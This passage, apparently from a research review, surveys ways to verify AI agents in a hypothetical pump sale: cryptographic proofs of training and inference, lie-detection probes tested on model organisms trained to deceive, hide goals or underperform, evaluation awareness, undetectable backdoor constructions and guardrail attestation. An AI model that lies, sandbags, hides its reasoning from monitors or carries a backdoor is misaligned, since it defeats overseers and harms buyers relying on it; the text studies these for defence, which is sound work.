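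According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof shows that the supplier didn't use examples from outside the approved data, skip or reorder updates, change the training settings or exceed agreed limits on parts of the data. If the supplier had adapted an open model that the laboratory had already tested, the proof would cover everything that happened to the model afterwards. The laboratory would still have to judge the approved data, because a supplier could follow the agreed training procedure exactly and still produce an unsafe model.

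#### What a few checked steps reveal

Checking only a random selection of steps takes less computation. The company first commits to the weights at regular points in the run. The verifier then picks some of the segments between these points, and the company has to show that each one leads from the weights committed at its start to those committed at its end. The order again matters, so *OVIG* (2026) selects segments only after the company has committed to its evidence.

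*SciCheck* (2026) calculates how well this works when the verifier re-runs the selected segments. If a company fabricated a share *s* of the run, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is at most

(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If one-tenth of a run is fabricated, a single check has only about a 10% chance of detecting it. The table compares this bound with the results of tests that used ten checks.

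| Share fabricated | Runs that should pass, at most | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31% to 49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% to 4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

One fabricated run passed because the company had actually computed 35 of the 50 steps in the selected segment before it stopped training. The verifier has to tolerate some error, since re-runs don't always match exactly. An exact proof of the segment would not need this tolerance.

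A verifier needs 298 checks to detect a 1% fabrication with 95% probability, whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million. In *SciCheck*, the verifier checks steps by re-running them, so it sees the weights and the data. Zero-knowledge proofs of the same steps would keep both secret, and at Kaizen's rate they would take about three days instead of 2.8 years.

Such checks are good at exposing a company that skipped much of the work, but they often miss a few malicious steps. If 10 steps out of 100,000 trained the model to lie about defects, 298 random checks would have a 3% chance of hitting one of them. The proof has to cover every step to rule them out.

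Someone could also hide content in the training program. *Training Witnesses* (2026) therefore requires the program to have a short description, measured in practice by the length of its source code. A short program can hold little hidden content, so what the model learned must have come from the declared data.

The table compares the statements that the buying agent could ask a peer to prove.

| Statement | Provable now? | Scale |
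|---|---|---|
| A probe's score on this reply is below a threshold | Not yet demonstrated, but known methods are enough | Should work for any model whose full forward pass a system can prove |
| An adapter reads only what a public monitor covers | Yes | 6.4 to 48 seconds per proof (Dahlem and Vieira) |
| The answer is the same for every input in a region | Yes, for small networks | 2.9 million weights in 226 seconds, without proved rounding (Zhong and colleagues) |
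| The model reached a certain score on a test set | Yes, at the cost of about one inference proof per example | About 30 billion weights if they are open; an estimated 131 seconds for 512 tokens at 13 billion if they are secret (Liang and colleagues) |
| Fine-tuning followed the declared procedure and data | Yes, for adapters | Language models with frozen original weights (*VeriLoRA*) |
| Every step of a full training run was correct | Only for small networks | 10.1 million weights at 15 minutes per step |
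| Most of a training run was genuine | Yes, by re-running random segments | 298 checks to detect a 1% fabrication with 95% probability |

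## What a proved reading says about beliefs and intentions

Suppose the supplier's operator proves that a deception probe gave a score of 0.02 when its agent wrote, "We know of no defect in these pumps." To conclude that the agent isn't deceiving it, the buying agent needs four premises:

1. The operator computed the score correctly from the committed model's activations.
2. On this model, low scores go together with honesty.
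3. They still do on this input, a negotiation that nobody used to train or test the probe.
4. An agent that is honest in this reply will also act as the buyer expects.

A zero-knowledge proof can establish only that the score was computed correctly. Evidence about whether the score reflects a belief or intention comes from experiments, nearly all of them on models whose weights the researchers had.

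### What counts as a lie

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, in which a lie is a statement that the model believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. The model's belief is defined as whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

This definition makes test data hard to collect. Researchers often study "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have some fault. But a model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex or come to believe it, and in either case it isn't lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Showing that a model holds a contrary belief is already a form of lie detection, so test sets tend to contain only lies that some method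 can detect.

Cooney and his co-authors trained 13 model organisms that state a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their replies. One of them treats every user as female. It uses the feminine verb form when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, but when a user asks whether it knows their gender, it replies that it has no information.

### How well probes detect lies

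Researchers in this area often use two measures of how well a detector works. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest replies it correctly labels honest. Guessing gives 0.5 on both.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

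They then tested this probe and two other detectors on prompted lies and on lies that came from training. The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the model's activations where it answers yes or no to whether it lied in its last message. The third detector uses the model's probability of answering yes to each of 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
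|---|---|---|
| Linear probe of 2025 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Across 31 open models, detection of prompted lies improved with model capability. On trained lies, the linear probe was almost useless at its threshold, which was in the wrong place, but it still had some ability to rank lies above honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.75. This matters because a statement such as "the score is below 0.1" depends entirely on the threshold.

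Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later reported much more encouraging results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, most of which included a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" In these transcripts, the lie contradicts something earlier in the conversation, such as a tool result. Their best probes also read many tokens and six layers at once, whereas a linear probe reads a single layer.

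On AI agents with secret side tasks, the strongest probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the model organisms from the earlier study and an eighth that they trained themselves. AUROC ranged from 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight, was 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and was 0.63 on one that underperforms at mathematics. But a much simpler method did about as well on these eight by comparing how likely the model is to admit the lie with how likely it is to deny it.

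With these probes, the operator would have more to prove. The operator would append the follow-up question to the negotiation, then run the model once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", because the score is the difference between the two readings. The proof would have to cover both continuations and the probe, which in one version is a small transformer.

### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

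A supplier's agent can say "We know of no defect" whether or not it knows of one. Al Zami and colleagues studied this situation with Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models and versions of them trained to lie. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that earlier tests showed it could answer. The benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUROC of 0.12 on this part, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

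The researchers first tried a direction in the activations that separates deceptive role-play from honest role-play. On these denials, it mostly responded to the wording. They then built a different direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same denial written after each one so that the wording couldn't distinguish lies from honest denials. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

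At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors compared caught half the lies on any model, and the best caught 47%.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, a laboratory that calibrates a probe on test questions learns little about ordinary negotiations. Cooney and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a capable model makes its lies easy to detect during evaluation and saves subtler ones for later. They knew of no study of this for lie detectors. Probes can detect a model's awareness of being tested, but not reliably. The six probes in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) had AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.83 and transferred unevenly to other data.

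### Readings in words

A probe tests for one property that someone chose in advance. Newer methods describe activations in ordinary language, which could reveal things nobody thought to look for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and writes a short description of it, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers using the method found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed their findings with other methods.

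An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. A description could identify an activation the way a library's shelf mark identifies a book, without saying what it is about. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what thought the activation encodes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate the released versions by reconstruction quality, which is also what they trained them for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a related test, which scores descriptions by how well they predict, can't separate a correct description from one that merely correlates with the truth.

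*Activation Oracles* (2025) instead trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, using examples with known answers. The buying agent could ask such an oracle whether the supplier's agent was hiding a defect. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that current oracles hallucinate and give vague answers, and that its own improvements increased capability only marginally. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that an oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right.

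Any description in words may also be limited in what it can cover. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the concepts a model can report are a small part of its processing, and that a much larger part runs automatically.

An operator could prove an oracle's answer with the same techniques as any other model output. The proof would take about as much computation as proving another reply, since the oracle is also a large language model. The answer might also reveal the supplier's lowest price.

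### Why a peer is harder to read

Detectors usually have to be fitted to one model. Cooney and colleagues trained theirs separately for every model, including each model organism, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did the same for the hidden goals. The buying agent can't fit a detector to weights it never sees.

It can't borrow a probe from another model either, because two models may represent the same thing with different numbers, even if they always give the same replies. Suppose a layer outputs *h* = (3, 4) and a probe has weights *w* = (2, 1), so the score is 10. A developer can rotate the activations by 90 degrees and adjust the surrounding weights so that the replies stay the same. The layer now outputs (−4, 3), and the old probe gives −5. Rotating the probe in the same way, to (−1, 2), restores the score of 10. Sable's conversion program applies a rotation of this general kind to reduce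 rounding errors, so a probe trained on the original model would need converting too.

To fit a probe, the independent laboratory needs examples of this particular model lying. It can prompt the model to lie, but the probes that worked on prompted lies did badly on lies that models had been trained to tell. The company that built the model also chose its weights, and developers can train models so that probe readings mislead. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors against such training, but they regard doing so as an important next step.

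The buying agent could also run the conversation through its own model and read that model's activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) did this by replaying conversations by Gemini, a closed model, through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on the activations had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsified statements, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive conversations at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. This method needs no proof and no cooperation from the supplier, but it uses only the text, so it can't distinguish a lie from an honest reply when the two conversations are identical.

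### What one clean reading is worth

Suppose the buying agent starts out thinking that one supplier in ten would lie about a defect. Let *p* be this starting probability, *r* the share of lies that the probe catches, and *f* the share of honest replies that it flags by mistake. After a clean reading, the probability of a lie is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model organism whose behaviour depends on the type of customer named in its system prompt. With enterprise customers, it steers questions about graphics processors towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies having this goal. With free customers, it behaves like the original model. For enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%, compared with 2% caught for free customers.

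The table applies the formula to this and other results, with *p* = 10%. The last column gives the probability of a lie if the probe raises an alarm.

| Detector and setting | Lies caught | False positives | Lie after a clean reading | Lie after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs, enterprise customers | 94% | 2% | 0.7% | 84% |
| Linear probe of 2025, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 2.9% | 89% |
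| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 4.7% | 76% |
| Best of six on Liars' Bench | 47% | 1% | 5.6% | 84% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 8.3% | 68% |
| Bird Labs, free customers | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |

The figures are only roughly comparable, since *AgentDecept* counts false alarms per turn and deception per conversation. Still, they show that the value of a clean reading depends heavily on the setting. A clean reading reduces the risk from one in ten to about one in 150 with the best rates, but leaves it unchanged with the worst.

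The buying agent usually won't know which row applies. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the probe works as badly here as it did for the free customers, and an 80% chance that it achieves the best rates. On average, the probe would then miss 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 98% = 24.4% of lies, and a clean reading would leave a 2.7% risk. About four fifths of that risk comes from the possibility that the probe doesn't work in this setting, which a stronger cryptographic proof can't reduce.

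An alarm is weaker evidence of a lie when lies are rare. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a probe with the best rates would flag about 2,092 of 100,000 replies, of which 94 would be lies. A buyer that broke off negotiations after every alarm would do so over about 21 honest replies for each lie.

### From an honest reply to honest conduct

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free customers the model takes on a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal, so its denial isn't a lie. This may explain the probe's poor result there. The same weights still steer enterprise customers. A buying agent that took its reading under one system prompt would therefore learn little about how the other agent behaves under a different one, and in the pump sale the operator writes the system prompt.

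Something similar may explain the weak result on the model that underperforms at mathematics. After further tests, the researchers concluded that this model doesn't necessarily believe it has the goal. When the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues also think it is probably possible to train a model with harmful goals that isn't aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest.

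An agent can also do harm without stating a falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their probes to detect statements the model believes to be false, and say they don't aim to catch ones that are true but misleading. The supplier's agent could answer the question about defects with "Every pump passed our factory inspection", which is true but leaves out complaints from customers. Or the operator could keep those complaints out of the prompt. The agent would then say it knows of no defect, even a perfect probe would classify it as honest, and the buyer would still receive faulty pumps.

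### Backdoors that an audit can't find

The laboratory's audit may not fill these gaps for the buying agent. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that for some kinds of model, an audit can't rule out a backdoor even if the auditor has every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes their strongest result, in which no one with realistic computing power can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one. The owner of the backdoor can make it misclassify any input by adding a small secret change.

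The theorem concerns a simple type of network. It multiplies the input *x* by many lists of random numbers *g*, adds a random offset *b* to each result, and computes features of the form

cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)).

Training sets only the weight of each feature in a final sum, whose sign determines the answer. To plant a backdoor, a dishonest trainer picks a secret change *s* and chooses each *g* so that *g*·*s* is close to a whole number plus a half. If *g*·*s* is 1.5, adding *s* to the input moves the cosine forward by one and a half turns, and a feature of 0.8 becomes −0.8. Every feature changes sign in this way, so the answer flips.

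An auditor who knew *s* would see the pattern at once, but to anyone else the lists look like ordinary random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these lists from random ones without *s*. This conjecture is known as the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem related to the lattice problems behind some post-quantum cryptography.

The trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the normal procedure on the real data, so a proof that the declared training took place would pass. Blocking this backdoor would also require proof that the random numbers came from a seed the trainer couldn't choose.

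Goldwasser and her co-authors also showed how to build a backdoor into any classifier by having the model secretly check whether the input contains a valid digital signature. Nobody without the signing key can produce such an input, so testing won't find the backdoor, but an auditor with the weights might notice the signature check. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to networks scrambled to hide how they work, and to language models.

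*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for a large class of deep feedforward networks, the weights of backdoored and honest models can follow almost the same probability distribution. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs in a reasonable time.

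A later paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025), gave a partial defence by showing that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, but a backdoored model returns 0 for the input 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 12, and runs the model on 19 (7 + 12) and on 12. The answers are 57 and 36, and their difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. The user never gave the model the input that triggers the backdoor. This works because the correct answers follow a known rule that connects different inputs. No such rule is known for questions about pumps.

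These theorems show that a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if its trainer set out to deceive the auditor. They don't show that any commercial language model contains a backdoor, and ordinary language-model training differs a good deal from the random-feature method. Undetectability means that nobody can tell a backdoored model from a clean one by examining them, but the guarantee doesn't cover an observer who watches the model process a triggered input. A probe reading taken during the sale could therefore, in principle, pick up something that the audit missed.

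### Proof that a check ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working system for a related problem. A developer says that a guardrail checks everything its agent writes, and users want evidence. The system uses a trusted execution environment instead of a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The developer puts a public program containing the guardrail into the protected hardware, which records a hash of it.
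2. The program loads the developer's private agent and passes every message through the guardrail.
3. The hardware signs a statement with the hash of the program and a hash of the user's message and the reply.
4. The user compares both hashes with the public program and the conversation.

In tests, users' checks detected every attempt to alter the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply. The protected hardware made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and signing added about a tenth of a second.

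The guardrails themselves were much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, caught 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. A fact-checking tool caught 81% of false claims. Since the guardrail has to be public, a dishonest developer can also search in private for harmful replies that it lets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety. Replacing the hardware with a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but it would not make the guardrails more accurate.

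### Agents that are easier to read

Some evidence suggests that readings will improve. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving as they added training data, with no sign of levelling off. Individual neurons may also be easier to interpret than researchers feared. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in very large models are now understandable. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in one early image model were understandable, but 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

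These networks became legible by accident, but a supplier that wanted buyers to trust its agent could design it to be legible. For example, the supplier could build the agent so that only a short ordinary program can issue the statement "no known defect". The program would search the inspection records and issue the statement only if it found no failures. A proof about this program would need no probe, because the program's code determines what the result means. The buyer would still have to ask whether the records were complete and whether the agent could make the same claim in other words.

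A supplier could also have its agent reason in writing and let an approved judge read the reasoning. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, such a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, far better than any probe they tested. This was partly because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed. This option may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

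Probes are also easier to train and test on narrower statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect something close to "This reply contradicts an inspection record in the prompt." A laboratory can create thousands of examples with known answers for that statement, but it has no comparable test for "This agent is honest."

Finally, the buying agent could ask for several readings. If five probes each catch 56.8% of lies and flag 2% of honest replies, and their errors are independent, a lie passes all five only 1.5% of the time. Five clean readings then reduce a 10% risk of a lie to 0.2%. But if a fifth of all lies are undetectable by any of the five probes, about 20% of lies pass all five and the remaining risk is 2.4%, even though each probe still catches 56.8% of lies overall. Five probes fitted to the same prompted lies are likely to share such a blind spot. A probe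 and a check of the inspection records are less likely to share one, because they can fail for different reasons.

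## Tying the proof to the system that acts

Suppose the supplier's operator runs the model that the laboratory tested, proves that the model produced its reply, and adds a clean probe reading. The operator then closes the session and hands the order to another program, which is instructed to ship the defective stock. Every proof is valid, but none covers the program that chose what to ship.

The theory of program games leaves this problem out by assuming that players see each other's real source code. A real agent would receive a file that its peer says is its source code. Which program controls a machine is a physical fact about that machine, and someone with access could read the memory and work out what the instructions do. The buying agent has no such access, and even a perfect copy of its peer wouldn't show whether the supplier has other agents, including some that it will switch on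 later.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers have already exploited this by impersonating their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. The researchers' system shows that an output came from the agent as declared. They consider stopping the host, which controls the machine, from steering the agent a separate and harder goal, and they don't claim to have reached it.

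### Reused and borrowed proofs

Suppose the supplier's agent truthfully wrote in January that it knew of no defect, and customers began to complain in March. The operator could resend the January reply in April, with its valid proof. The buying agent can prevent this by sending a fresh random number, called a challenge, that the proof must cover. Grigor and colleagues list the lack of such a check as a limitation of their system.

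If the prover only adds the challenge to the hash that generates the verifier's questions, the operator can make a new proof of the January computation. Putting the challenge in the prompt means the model has to run again, but a model that reads January's records will probably repeat January's answer, so the proof also has to cover the date and source of the records.

A supplier without a tested model could still forward the buyer's challenge to an honest competitor's agent and pass off the competitor's answer and proof as its own. To prevent this, the prompt can name the order and the public signing keys of the buyer and the seller. The honest competitor would see that the seller's key isn't its own and refuse.

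*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) applies the same idea to much simpler proofs about single numbers. The hash behind each proof covers the challenge, the action, both agents' identities and the version of the rule. In tests, the verifier rejected valid proofs that arrived with a different challenge, order or rule version.

Giving the model its own signing key wouldn't prove that a message came from it, because whoever controls the computer can copy the key and sign anything with it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that holding a key doesn't show which code is running, so they use a commitment to the program as the agent's identity. The proof then serves as a signature, because nobody can make a valid proof for a message that the program didn't produce. The supplier still needs a key to show which company will answer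 for the order. A key that even the operator can't copy requires protected hardware.

In a long negotiation, the operator could also leave out turns or change their order. Lin and colleagues prevent this with recursion, where each turn's proof also shows that the previous turn's proof was valid. The last proof then covers the whole conversation in order.

But a valid chain doesn't show that only one conversation took place. The operator could go back to the third turn, try several tool results, and continue from the one that led to the best offer. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that a host can similarly choose which authentic outputs to reveal. As with probe readings, the buying agent can limit this by making the operator commit to every input before seeing the challenge and the sampling seed.

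### Actions that require a proof

After the model replies, ordinary software turns the reply into an order, a payment or a shipment. The operator can change the action at that point. A gateway can prevent this by carrying out only actions that arrive with a valid proof.

In Gopalakrishna's example, a trading agent has to show that a client's order is within a limit of $10 million without revealing the amount. The gateway refuses any order that has no proof, an altered proof, or a proof that belongs to another order. Each proof takes only about six milliseconds to make because it concerns one number, not a language model. The protection fails if the trading system also accepts orders from elsewhere, because a dishonest agent can then bypass the gateway.

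*Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* applies the same principle to payments for AI services. x402 is a standard that lets agents pay for online services but doesn't check what they get for their money. The design adds an escrow, which works in five steps:

1. The provider quotes a price that refers to one particular model and to a commitment to the client's input.
2. The client signs a payment authorisation that covers every term of the request, so nobody can change a term later.
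3. The provider sends the answer immediately and starts making the proof.
4. A public program on a blockchain checks the proof. If it is valid, the program releases the payment and publishes the output in the same transaction.
5. If no valid proof arrives before a deadline, the client can take the money back.

In tests, proofs took 2 to 22 seconds and settlement cost about 1.8 cents per request. The design currently suits models with up to tens of millions of weights. Models of that size can score or classify something, but the supplier's agent needs far more weights.

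A gateway can also protect against later changes to the weights. A proof made on Monday doesn't show which model handles a warranty claim on Friday. If the gateway requires a separate proof for each action, checked against the same commitment, a replacement model can't act through it.

Such changes can also happen by accident. The escrow's developer found that one deployed verifier had for a time been generated from an older key than the published one. The key is a file that identifies the model's computation. Anyone can now check without the weights, in 0.28 seconds, that the verifier matches the key. Checking that the key matches the advertised model requires the weights, so for a secret model this would be another task for the laboratory.

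### Instructions, tools and false inputs

An agent's behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, its memory and its tools. Grigor and colleagues describe all the declared parts in an "Agent Identity Document", which lists the model, each tool and how to check each one. A hash of the document serves as the agent's identity.

Grigor and colleagues tested this method on a trading agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent's proofs come from a notary, which and the agent's host must set up the encrypted connection to the model provider's website together. The notary can't read the text sent over the connection, but it signs a commitment to that text, so the host can later show what the website sent. An authenticated decision took 5.8 seconds on average. The method shows which company's server replied but not which model that server ran, and they assume that the provider is honest.

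Wang and colleagues remove that assumption in their system, zkAgent. It produces a single proof of the whole run, which covers the model's computation and ties each tool result to separate evidence of where it came from. Proving one run of a coding assistant took about 100 seconds.

Some agents find new tools while they are running. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) criticises Binding Agent ID because an agent's program and the commitment both stay the same when the agent gains a tool. An agent certified to write and test code could add a web browser without affecting its identity. Zhou's certificates cover the model and the complete list of tools, and any change to the list invalidates the certificate. For a closed-source tool, however, the list contains only a hash of the public description, so the tool's owner could change what it does without changing the hash.

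Zhou also proves that one unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks verification for every agent after it. If the supplier's agent relies on a summary from a warehouse agent that provides no proof, the supplier's agent can prove only that it read the summary.

#### The source-integrity gap

Gopalakrishna calls a related problem the "source-integrity gap". A proof concerns the value the prover committed to, which may differ from the value in the official records. In the trading example, an agent with an order for $12.5 million could commit to $7.35 million and give a sound proof that $7.35 million is below the limit.

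The simplest remedy is for the system that holds the records to make the proof itself, or at least to sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna also combines the proof with a hardware attestation. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment and the challenge, and the proof covers a hash of the attestation, so a dishonest agent can't replace one without the other. So far, Gopalakrishna has tested this only with a mock attestation authority.

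An attestation shows which program read the value but not what data the operator gave it. The program must therefore open its own encrypted connection to the records, so that the rest of the machine can delay the data but not alter them.

Even this can't correct a record that was wrong from the start. An inspector who tests one pump and signs for forty produces a false record with a valid signature. The supplier's agent would then be honest and its proof valid, but the buyer would still have no good evidence about 39 of the pumps.

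### One sale, message by message

The remedies can be combined in one exchange. Suppose order 417 is for forty pumps. Let *C* be the laboratory's commitment to the weights, *D* a hash of the agent's hidden prompt, memory and tools, and *n* the buying agent's challenge.

| Message | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory publishes *C* with its test results | Which weights it tested | Who uses them |
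| The supplier signs a statement that its sales agent consists of *C* and *D* | Which company answers for the agent | Whether the statement is true |
| The inspection firm signs a record for the forty serial numbers | Who made the record | Whether the record is accurate |
| The supplier signs a commitment to all the inputs for its next reply | That it can't change them later | Whether it left anything out |
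| The buying agent sends *n*, both companies' keys and the order number | Nothing yet, but it ties the coming proof to this sale | |
| The supplier's agent sends its offer, which states that it knows of no defect | What the supplier says | Which program wrote it |
| The operator sends a proof that the model behind *C*, set up according to *D*, wrote the offer after reading *n* and the committed inputs | That the tested model wrote this offer, for this sale, from this record | What else the supplier is running, and what it will ship |
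| The buyer's payment system checks the proof and pays into escrow | That the buyer's money moves only for a proved offer | Whether the pumps are sound |
| A second inspector signs for the delivered pumps, and the escrow pays the supplier | That an independent inspector accepted the goods | Defects that the inspector missed |

FlashProve can't produce the proof of the offer, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens and doesn't cover tools. But much of the buyer's protection comes from the escrow and the second inspection, which would work without any proof about the model. The proof is most useful for things inspectors can't see, such as whether the supplier's agent knew of complaints from other customers.

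### What else is running

No proof of computation can show that a peer is running nothing else. Suppose an honest operator's machine runs the committed model and answers every challenge correctly. If the operator then uses a second machine in another building to run a program that plans how to cheat, the first machine still sends the same messages. A verifier that sees only those messages can't distinguish the two cases, so it has to accept both or reject both. Better cryptography can't change this, because the argument doesn't depend on how the proofs work.

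The verifier therefore needs physical evidence, such as how much hardware the peer has, how much power it uses or how quickly it responds.

#### Accounting for all the hardware

Most of the research on such evidence concerns treaties between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking a country's declared uses of AI chips and showing that it has no undeclared ones. Proofs of inference can help check declared uses. Ruling out undeclared ones means accounting for all the work in known data centres and searching for hidden ones, with help from whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think countries could eventually do this, but many of the necessary technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attack.

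*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a larger design around such devices. The auditor picks random samples of the traffic, and computers inside the facility repeat the declared work to check whether it accounts for the samples. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace this repetition once they become practical.

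Cankaya's design relies on deterrence, so it doesn't have to catch every violation. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If the supplier would gain $50,000 by cheating and lose $1 million if caught, any chance of detection above 5% is enough.

These methods work at too large a scale for the pump sale. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, but eight processors are enough to run a model with 400 billion weights. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which reviews ways of tracking chips, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, though a program that swaps one shipment for another could run on a laptop.

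#### Using up the spare capacity

The verifier could instead keep the peer too busy to run anything besides the committed model. If the peer's hardware can do ten units of work per second and the model needs three, the verifier could demand solutions to puzzles that take up the other seven. This fails if the peer has hardware that the verifier doesn't know about, has understated how fast its known hardware is, or has found a faster way to solve the puzzles.

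Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, implemented a version of this on one graphics processor. The processor computes a checksum of the checking program's own code, using all its cores and as many registers as possible, so any added instruction either changes the result or causes a measurable delay. But the verifier has to know the exact hardware, run on the same computer, and be sure no faster processor is helping. A remote buying agent usually can't meet these conditions. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) combines four tests of this general kind, but they give only statistical signs of what a processor is doing.

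A verifier can also fill a machine's memory. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes a method in which the machine fills its memory with values computed from a seed, and the verifier then asks for values from random places. The machine has about one millisecond to answer. Its main processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, but recomputing a missing value takes at least 65,536. A correct answer in time therefore shows that the machine had stored the value, which leaves no room there for a hidden program.

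The machine has to erase everything at once, or it could move a hidden program from one part to another. From tests on smaller hardware, samdorey estimates that erasure would take 43 minutes for one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system without its disks, and possibly more than 24 hours with them. Up to a gigabyte would remain unerased, enough for a small language model.

A wipe shows only that the machine is clean at that moment. *notes on software based compute usage verification* discusses whether an owner could prove continuously that a machine does little besides one permitted computation. If the machine is idle, the verifier can keep its memory full of random data and audit it constantly, although the owner might move work to a disk or another processor. If the machine does useful work, the proposal relies on scrambling the program so thoroughly that the owner can't use its intermediate results.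 Known scrambling methods would add an enormous amount of computation.

#### Inspected hardware

If both sides trusted the chips, the chips could report everything they ran. Cankaya advises against relying on such reports between rival countries. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

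In Cankaya's design, each side therefore uses its own chips and compares their outputs with the other side's. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple ones that inspectors can examine under a microscope, such as optical splitters, which copy a signal from one glass fibre into two.

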